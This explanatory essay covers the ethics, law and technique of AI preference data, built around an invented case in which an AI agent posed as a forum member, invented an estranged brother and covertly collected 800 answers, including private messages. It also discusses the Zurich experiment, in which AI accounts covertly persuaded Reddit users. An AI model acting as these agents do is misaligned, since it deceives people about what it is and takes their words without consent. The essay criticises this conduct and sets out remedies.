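Training on forum preferences dates back to at least 2021, when *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* used votes on Reddit and StackExchange, with 1.1 million pairs from Reddit alone. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset followed in 2022. It has 385,000 comparisons between comments from 18 Reddit communities, on subjects from cooking to legal advice, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). The dataset's preferences were inferred without asking the voters anything. A comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later and still scored higher. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that comparing scores alone would favour older comments, which have had longer to collect votes.

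This is copying rather than covert elicitation. No agent invented a brother or chose the wording, so those two faults are absent. The problems of self-selection and approval remain, and the voters never agreed to have their votes used to train a model.

Repeating the exercise today would also bring in more manipulation. Marketers now plant posts on Reddit hoping that chatbots will repeat them. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that a biohacking forum banned new posts about peptides and hormone therapy for this reason. According to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), Reddit caught 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day in the first quarter of the year. Reddit attributes the rise more to better detection than to extra spam. The Stanford collection's age is probably an advantage for a dataset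 of human votes.

Other datasets come from people who knew they were judging AI. PRISM, published in 2024, recorded how 1,500 people from 75 countries chose among responses from 21 models. But these participants were not representative. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) notes that over 65% were white and more than 40% came from the United States and Britain.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues built a larger dataset, Community Alignment, from 3,603 annotators in five countries. They paid the annotators $28 to $90 an hour, trained them all, tested their attention, and checked the explanations that accompany 44% of the choices. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so a curator can see where people disagree, which a single answer per prompt can't show. Hourly pay is good evidence that annotators knew they were labelling data, but a curator should still ask for the wording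 they agreed to.

Agarwal and colleagues instead had language models turn answers from an existing survey of values in 92 countries into about 500,000 synthetic comparisons, covering 100 respondents from each of 20 countries. A simple classifier could guess from these comparisons which of five countries a respondent came from 78% of the time, compared with 89% from the original survey answers, so the comparisons kept most of the national differences. But no respondent saw the responses they supposedly preferred. Agreeing to a survey about values is also not obviously agreeing to have the answers used to train a chatbot, so consent needs checking here too.

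| Dataset | How it got the preferences | Comparisons | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | Copied votes on Reddit comments | 385,000 | Nobody asked the voters |
| PRISM | Volunteers compared chatbot responses | 27,172 | Mostly Western participants |
| Community Alignment | Paid annotators compared varied responses | 233,319 | Only five countries |
| PLURAL | Models wrote comparisons from survey answers | About 500,000 | No person made the choices |
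| The letter forum (invented) | An agent posed as a member | 800 | All the faults above, and no consent |

### Whether unpaid answers are more honest

Some developers would still prefer the forum because its members answer to help, while paid annotators may want to finish quickly. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a finding that 34% of participants on a large crowdsourcing platform had used language models to answer open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open question. When an annotator asks a chatbot which letter is better, the reward model is trained on the chatbot's preference instead of the annotator's.

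Forum votes also contain useful information. Kumar and colleagues found that raters who couldn't see the votes scored the top Reddit comment higher on every measure than a comment at the 90th percentile. In *WorldPM*, the StackExchange version predicted Chatbot Arena choices slightly better than ArmoRM, an established reward model (62.8% against 60.2%).

This is a good argument for using unpaid people with real problems, but an agent doesn't need to pose as one of them. The votes in both studies came from people who were reading each other's posts. The company could get something similar by inviting customers who really are writing to a relative to choose between two drafts and, if they agree, share their choice. Those customers would have good reason to choose carefully.

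Unpaid answers are also harder to check. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers are infeasible with anonymous users. It suggests showing people responses from a stronger and a weaker model, and giving more weight to those who tend to pick the stronger model's. An honest product could do this, but each person on the forum answered only once, which is too little to judge anyone's reliability.

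The 6% failure rate on Prolific is not far above the 2.4% among people tested in person, so a well-chosen paid panel with its own detection tests can be mostly human.

### An admission checklist

A curator can accept a set of answers, reject it, or put it in quarantine. Quarantine means storing the answers separately, with restricted access and no training, until a fixed date by which someone must resolve the problem or delete them. The curator should start at the top of this list and stop at the first row that applies:

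| What the curator finds | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent concealed what it was, and the respondents have not since agreed to training | Reject | They never agreed to this use, and nobody can tell how the truth would have changed their answers |
| Private messages or health details without specific permission | Reject | The model doesn't need them to learn which letter people prefer |
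| No provenance record | Quarantine | The answers may be legitimate, but they could equally have come from a covert agent |
| Respondents agreed after learning the truth | Quarantine | They have given permission, but the answers may still be biased, and withdrawals can bias what remains; compare them with a small open survey first |
| Copied votes or threads, with authors' permission still unclear | Quarantine | Public access is not permission, and the votes need checking for manipulation |
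| Many respondents fail tests for AI | Quarantine | Screening may save the rest; reject the source if it can't |
| The choice survives but the question doesn't | Quarantine | Without its context, advice for one situation becomes a rule for all of them |
| Respondents differ greatly from the model's users | Accept after weighting | The answers are genuine, but they describe the wrong mix of people |
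| Informed respondents, full context, screened for bots | Accept, with every individual choice | A majority label alone would teach the model false certainty |

All 800 forum answers fail at the first row, including the 680 public ones and any replies to a question that didn't mention the invented brother. The company should not use the 55% total as a training target either, because it has the same unknown bias as the answers behind it, even though it may no longer identify anyone.

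Quarantine does not give a company any legal right to the data. If European law applies and the company has found no lawful basis, it can keep the answers only for as long as it needs to contact the people who gave them and delete the data.

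## Telling people afterwards and removing their answers

All 800 answers in the invented example fail the admission check, so the letter company can't train on them. But it still has them in a log, and possibly in a trained model too, and 800 people still think they helped another member with a family quarrel. The company has to tell them that they were answering an AI agent, and then remove their answers. Removing answers from a table is easy, but removing them from a model is much harder.

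### The order of work

1. Stop the agent. Revoke its access to the forum, and pause every training run and data export that includes the answers. An agent left running may go on chatting in private about a brother it made up.
2. Preserve the evidence. Copy the log, the operator's instructions, the model version and the agent's posts to a store that the project team can't edit, and switch off automatic deletion.
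3. Trace the answers. Follow their identifiers from the log to every table, summary and model, and list everyone outside the company who has a copy. This comes before the notices because people will ask where their words went.
4. Notify each respondent, and tell the forum's moderators. If the collection was research, the ethics board needs a report too.
5. Offer a choice about any further use, with a date by which the company will act.
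6. Delete what the company may not keep, and tell everyone who received a copy to do the same.
7. Repair any model that has learned from the answers.

Deleting personal data can destroy evidence of the company's conduct, but much of that evidence is in its instructions and the agent's posts, which the company can keep after removing anything that repeats a respondent's words. The GDPR also lets a controller keep data that it needs for legal claims. A respondent can ask the company to freeze unlawfully processed data instead of erasing it. The woman who wrote about her depression might prefer this if she plans to complain.

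A company that can reach people directly should do so rather than rely on a public announcement. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft, give the example of a developer that collects two years of discussion from a closed group of 5,000 people. The data include their names and email addresses, so the developer should inform each of them. The letter company has only 800 people to contact, all through one forum. A single public post, like the one planned for the Reddit awards study, would help only people who no longer read their messages.

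The notice to the woman in the invented example might read:

> On 3 October you answered a post about two letters to an estranged brother. An AI agent wrote that post for our company, and the brother does not exist. We kept your private message, and on 20 October we used your choice of letter to train a model that scores letters. We should have told you before you answered. We will delete your message and your choice on 31 January. You can tell us on this page if we may keep using your choice.

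The notice doesn't mention her illness, in case someone else can see her account. She is about to learn that an account she trusted was fake, so the notice should come from an account that names the company, and the moderators should be able to confirm that it is genuine. A person should answer any replies.

### What debriefing can repair

Debriefing corrects a false belief, so someone who has wondered for weeks whether the brother wrote back can stop wondering. Debriefing also makes the other remedies possible, because people can't withdraw their answers from a company they don't know about.

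Telling people afterwards can't give them back their time, and it may hurt them. The woman who described her treatment to help a stranger now learns that a company's staff could read about it. That is a reason to write the notice carefully, but the company should still send it, because it has her message either way and she can't do anything about that until she knows.

Later agreement doesn't make the original collection consensual. Suppose she replies that she would have answered anyway and that the company may use her choice. The company has her permission from then on, but it did not have it on 3 October or when it trained the model. Under the GDPR, too, consent covers only later processing. Even if she forgives the company for what it did earlier, that doesn't mean she had agreed to it.

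If deception defeats consent only when it hides a deal-breaker, as Dougherty argues, her saying yes afterwards is some evidence that she validly agreed to *answer* in the first conversation. The evidence is weak, because people may say yes out of politeness or because the matter seems closed. On Bromwich and Millum's view, her later yes would not affect whether her original consent was valid.

### Counting the people who agree

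Suppose the notices reach 600 of the 800 people. The other 200 have left the forum or block messages from strangers. Of the 600 people reached, 90 refuse, 210 agree and 300 do not reply.

| Rule | Answers kept | Whose answers the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | 210 | Only people who said yes |
| Opt-out | 510 | People who said yes, and people who got the notice but didn't reply |
| Opt-out without checking delivery | 710 | Everyone who didn't refuse, including 200 people who never got the notice |

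The 710 figure is indefensible, because someone can't turn down an offer they never received. The serious choice is between 210 and 510.

Suppose that 147 of the 210 people who agreed prefer letter A. That is 70%, compared with 55% of the original 800, and the score gap in the Bradley–Terry model rises from about 0.20 to ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85. Nobody has changed their mind, and the other 590 people split almost evenly, with 293 for letter A, so the shift comes entirely from who agreed. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a random 210 of the 800 would include about 116 supporters of letter A, and rarely more than 130. Perhaps people who like an apologetic letter are also more willing to forgive a company.

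A model could exaggerate this bias. With the penalty used earlier (β = 0.1), a policy that began by writing both letters equally often would, if trained to the optimum, write letter A 99.98% of the time instead of 88%.

Keeping the silent people's answers would probably reduce the distortion. If 150 of those 300 prefer letter A, the opt-out rule gives 297 out of 510, or 58%, and a gap of 0.33. This is the best argument for the opt-out rule, which also has a precedent in research. The psychologists' code lets people withdraw their data after a debriefing, so the data of those who do nothing stay in the study. But an ethics board will usually have approved that study in advance, and the letter company had no such approval. Its only permission would be people's silence, and some of the 300 may not have opened the message.

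European law also rules this out, because silence is not consent under the GDPR. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), on personal data in AI models, recommends extra safeguards for developers that rely on legitimate interests, including an unconditional opt-out before training and a waiting period between collecting data and using them. The letter company can't rely on legitimate interests.

The company should therefore use the opt-in rule and accept that the 210 answers are a biased sample. It should not reweight them so that letter A gets 55% again, because that figure comes partly from people who refused to let their answers be used. A new survey that asks openly is a better check on the bias. About 200 new respondents would usually be enough to distinguish 55% from 70%, and the company could then train on their answers instead.

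### Erasure, objection and the research exceptions

Whatever the company offers respondents, Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have their data erased if the controller processed it unlawfully. The letter company has no lawful basis, so all 800 people can demand erasure where the GDPR applies. The EDPB points out that regulators can also order erasure when nobody has asked for it, so the 300 people who stayed silent don't have to do anything to be entitled to deletion.

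An operator that has deleted the usernames may not know who wrote which answer. According to the EDPB, the operator doesn't have to collect new information just to find out. But someone who supplies enough information to identify her answer, for example by quoting it, can use her rights again.

A university with a lawful basis for its study can sometimes refuse to erase a person's data. Article 17 has an exception for research, but only where erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The EDPB reads this narrowly and expects the university to consider each person's circumstances. Erasure is less likely to seriously impair a study with many participants than one with few. The EDPB's example of a justified refusal involves a history of open-source software that shows who wrote what and when. A developer who has changed his first name asks the researchers to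 remove an entry under his old one, and they may refuse because the research has to show the record as it was.

The letter study would still be possible if people withdrew their answers. One withdrawal would hardly change the result. Removing 90 answers could matter more. If all 90 people had chosen letter A, its share would fall to 49%, and if they had all chosen letter B, letter A's share would rise to 62%. But the university could still publish the result and report how many people withdrew.

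The Article 21 right to object applies when the controller relies on public interest or legitimate interests. A person can object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the controller must then stop processing their data unless it can prove compelling grounds to continue. If the objection succeeds, an erasure request should normally succeed too. For research, the controller can refuse an objection if it needs the data for a task in the public interest. The EDPB would also let a private institute use this exception if its legitimate interest coincides with a public one.

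The controller still has to consider the circumstances of the person who objects. The EDPB mentions someone whose rare disease could identify them even in coded data. The woman could similarly explain that the mentions of her sister, her treatment and the date would let a relative recognise her. Brevity isn't a reason to dismiss an objection, and the university can ask for more detail if it has doubts.

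National law can also narrow these rights. Denmark, Finland and Italy have research exemptions under Article 89 of the GDPR, which permits limits on the right to object but not on the right to erasure. Researchers should tell people about any such limits at the start, but with the letter agent, nobody told them anything at that point.

### Repairing a model that has already learned

Suppose the company mixed the 800 answers with other data to make a million comparisons, trained a reward model on those comparisons, and used that model's scores to train an assistant. Deleting the table of answers afterwards would not change the reward model or the assistant.

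The cleanest repair is to retrain the reward model without the 800 rows. This requires the original training data, the code, and identifiers that show which rows to leave out. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, a short piece of text. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on a million comparisons that each contain two 500-token letters, would therefore need about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. One H100, a widely used AI chip, could do this in about 33 hours at 40% of its top speed, which would cost around $100 at $3 an hour.

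But the assistant people use would not change, because its training has finished. To change it, the company must also restore a copy from before it learned from the reward model's scores, and train that copy with the new reward model. If the assistant is the same size and writes 16 letters for each of a million prompts, it has to learn from 8 billion tokens. That takes about 270 hours and $800, not counting the time needed to write and score the letters. Retraining a large commercial assistant would cost far more, and its developer would have to repeat the safety tests and replace the model its customers use.

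Machine unlearning is meant to remove information from a model without retraining it from scratch. Typically, developers train the finished model a little further so that it does worse on the data they want it to forget but behaves about the same elsewhere. This can take far less computation than retraining a large model, but it is hard to show that the information has gone.

Tests suggest that unlearning often hides information instead of removing it. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues examined unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness. The models kept about 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, but compressing their weights to 4-bit numbers, a routine way to make models cheaper to run, raised this to 83%. In another 2024 study, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts they had supposedly forgotten, and the models recovered 88% of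 their accuracy from before unlearning on other forgotten facts.

Methods have changed since then, but the EDPB wrote in July 2026 that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. It considers unlearning a possible alternative to retraining or output filters if the technology can one day guarantee deletion.

For most of the letter data, it isn't clear what unlearning would mean. If the 800 answers were the only data on these two letters, removing one vote for letter A would change the score gap from 0.2007 to 0.1984. No realistic test of the model could show whether that vote still affected it, so someone who wants her vote removed has to trust the company's training records.

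The woman's message is a better candidate for unlearning if a developer trained on its text, because testers can at least check whether the model repeats it or reveals her illness. The developer could filter such outputs immediately and try unlearning while it prepares to retrain. It should not tell her that her message is gone until the retrained model has replaced the old one.

| Repair | What it achieves | What it costs in the example |
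|---|---|---|
| Retrain the reward model | Future scores no longer depend on the answers, but the existing assistant doesn't change | About $100 |
| Retrain the reward model, then the assistant | Removes the answers' influence from both | At least $900, plus writing and scoring letters, and new tests |
| Machine unlearning | May stop a model repeating a message, with no proof that it has forgotten it | Usually less than retraining a large model, plus the cost of testing |

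None of this affects copies elsewhere. Another developer may have collected the 680 public answers from the forum, or trained its own model on the assistant's letters. The company can tell known recipients to delete what it gave them, but it can't trace everyone who read a public thread.

### What European regulators can order

A regulator that finds unlawful training can fine the company, suspend the processing or order it to erase the affected part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* allows an order to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The order must be proportionate, and regulators can consider the risk to people, how serious the breach is, the amount of data, the technical and financial feasibility, and whether retraining would be enough. For 800 identifiable rows among a million, retraining seems more likely than a permanent ban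 on the assistant.

The Opinion also considers what happens to a model after someone has built it unlawfully. Here is how it might apply to the letters:

| Situation | Invented example | Effect on later use |
|---|---|---|
| The developer uses a model that contains personal data | The letter company's assistant can repeat the woman's message | Regulators decide case by case, and the unlawful start counts against relying on legitimate interests later |
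| Another company uses a model that contains personal data | A greeting-card firm buys that assistant | The buyer should have checked where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a breach |
| The model contains no personal data | A reward model learned only from choices between A and B | The GDPR doesn't apply to running the model, so the unlawful collection shouldn't affect that use |

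If an operator collects answers covertly, it gets only limited protection by stripping out everything personal and keeping what the anonymous model learned. A company can't just assert that a model is anonymous, and regulators can still take action over the original collection. National law may go further. The Opinion mentions an Italian rule under which nobody can use data processed in breach of data protection law.

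The Opinion analyses only training without a lawful basis, not failures to inform people, which are at least as serious in the letter case. It also predates the *SRB* ruling on coded comments and the guidelines on anonymisation and web scraping that the EDPB adopted in July 2026. *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), explains that the guidelines take account of that ruling. The guidelines will matter to anyone who claims that a reward model is anonymous.

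The web scraping guidelines use an argument from a case about search engines, which have some leeway when they come across sensitive data by accident. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) objects that a search engine can remove a result for one person on request, while a developer can only filter its model's output. The objection is fair, since the leeway made sense partly because the search engine could undo the harm. The letter agent could hardly use this argument anyway, because it solicited the private messages it received.

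Ireland's Data Protection Commission took a firmer position on private messages in its *Statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (4 December 2026). Several large technology companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents could read in users' accounts. The regulator told them that this would not comply with the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. It was concerned about people who write to someone without knowing that an agent can read the messages. The 120 people who wrote privately to the letter agent also did not know that an agent would read their messages, although in their case the agent was the recipient. The company should remove those messages first.

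### When the FTC has ordered companies to delete models

The American approach depends less on whether a model still contains personal data. The FTC has ordered companies to delete models because they built them with data they shouldn't have had, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, explained that companies should lose the benefits of the data as well as the data itself, in a statement that appears in Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021).

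- Cambridge Analytica (2019): Gesser, Rubin and Gressel explain that the FTC ordered the company to destroy algorithms derived from data that it had collected without the necessary notice and consent.
- Everalbum (2021): this photo app kept pictures after users had deactivated their accounts, and misled people about facial recognition. The FTC made it delete those users' pictures, and the models it had developed from users' uploads.
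- WW and Kurbo (2022): the company formerly called Weight Watchers collected children's data through an app without parental consent. Lathrop GPM's *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Disgorgement* reports that it had to destroy the data and any models based on them, and pay $1.5 million.
- Rite Aid (2023): the FTC told the pharmacy chain to delete images from its facial recognition system and any algorithms developed from them. It also had to direct third parties to do the same.

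According to the JOLT Digest, FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra contrasted the Everalbum settlement with earlier ones in which Google paid $170 million and Facebook paid $5 billion, but both were allowed to keep their algorithms.

Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024) quotes the Everalbum order as covering models developed "in whole or in part" with the unlawfully collected data, and gives the deadline as 90 days. An order with the same wording would cover the letter company's whole reward model, even though the 800 answers are only 0.08% of the million comparisons. It would arguably cover the assistant too, since the company used the reward model to train it. A European regulator would have to consider whether deleting everything was proportionate.

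These orders can work. Everalbum, by then called Paravision, confirmed in its compliance report that it had deleted the models. But Cambridge Analytica did not contest its case and the other three companies settled, so these cases don't show how a court would rule if a company fought such an order. The FTC would also first have to prove that the letter agent's deception was material.

A 2026 case is closer to the situation of a developer that gets answers from someone else. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company, without telling the users. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai deleted the photos and the models trained on them after OkCupid settled with the FTC in March. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. The settlement bars OkCupid from misrepresenting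 its privacy practices but includes no fine.

The settlement doesn't require OkCupid to tell its users what happened, either. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that many earlier privacy orders required companies to notify people. Deleting the model takes away the company's gain, but the people in the photos may never find out that the model existed. If a letter company deleted everything without telling anyone, its 800 respondents would be in the same position.

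### Reusing data that someone gathered wrongly

Kokil Jaidka and Saifuddin Ahmed reused the Zurich accounts' comments for their 2026 paper *How Far Did They Go?*. They argue that ignoring such episodes doesn't reduce the risk. Persuasive AI systems already operate on many platforms, and people who write rules for them need evidence of how the systems behave. The paper analyses only the AI accounts' side of each conversation, using publicly released text, and doesn't repeat or extend the experiment. Jaidka and Ahmed treat the work as exempt from ethics review because the text is public, was not written by humans and, they write, contains no personally identifiable information about anyone.

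The exemption is open to question. The AI accounts replied to particular people and often referred to their identities. Some comments in the paper appear to quote members' words, which anyone could search for. The team also tailored some replies to details it had inferred about the recipient, so an AI-written comment can reveal something about that person. Jaidka and Ahmed have put their dataset online, which makes this information harder to control.

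The anaesthetist Henry Beecher made an older argument against using such data at all. In 1966 he described 22 medical studies he considered unethical, and argued that journals should not publish improperly obtained data even when they are valuable. He reasoned that fewer researchers would run such experiments if they knew they could never publish the results, and accepted that medicine would lose some knowledge.

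Beecher's argument is strong against the Zurich team's own draft, which the team withdrew. It is weaker against the 2026 paper, because the people who ran the experiment gain almost nothing from it. They are still anonymous, and the paper documents how their accounts misled people. But nobody asked the members about this use either, and Reddit's permission to release the comments doesn't replace the members' permission. Some members may want the tactics exposed, while others may want their involvement forgotten.

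On balance the study seems defensible, mainly because it uses the deceivers' words to explain the deception. An ethics board should still have reviewed it, and a version without quotations or links to threads would have been safer.

Training a persuasive model on the same comments would be much harder to defend, because the developer would profit from what the deception revealed about changing people's minds. The developer may also struggle to remove what the model has learned, whereas researchers can correct or withdraw a paper. Most readers could also check a percentage in a paper more easily than they could find out how a few hundred comments had changed an assistant.

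Some research can do more harm than some training. A researcher who published members' replies with their inferred ethnicities could hurt them badly. A forum could train a detector on the AI-written comments to catch similar accounts, which would help the people the experiment wronged. Whether a use is training or research matters less than whose words someone uses, whether those people can refuse, and who benefits.

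After deleting the answers, the letter company could apply this distinction by giving outside researchers the agent's own posts and private messages, minus anything that repeats what respondents said. The researchers could then find out how the story of the brother changed between conversations without reading any of the 800 replies.
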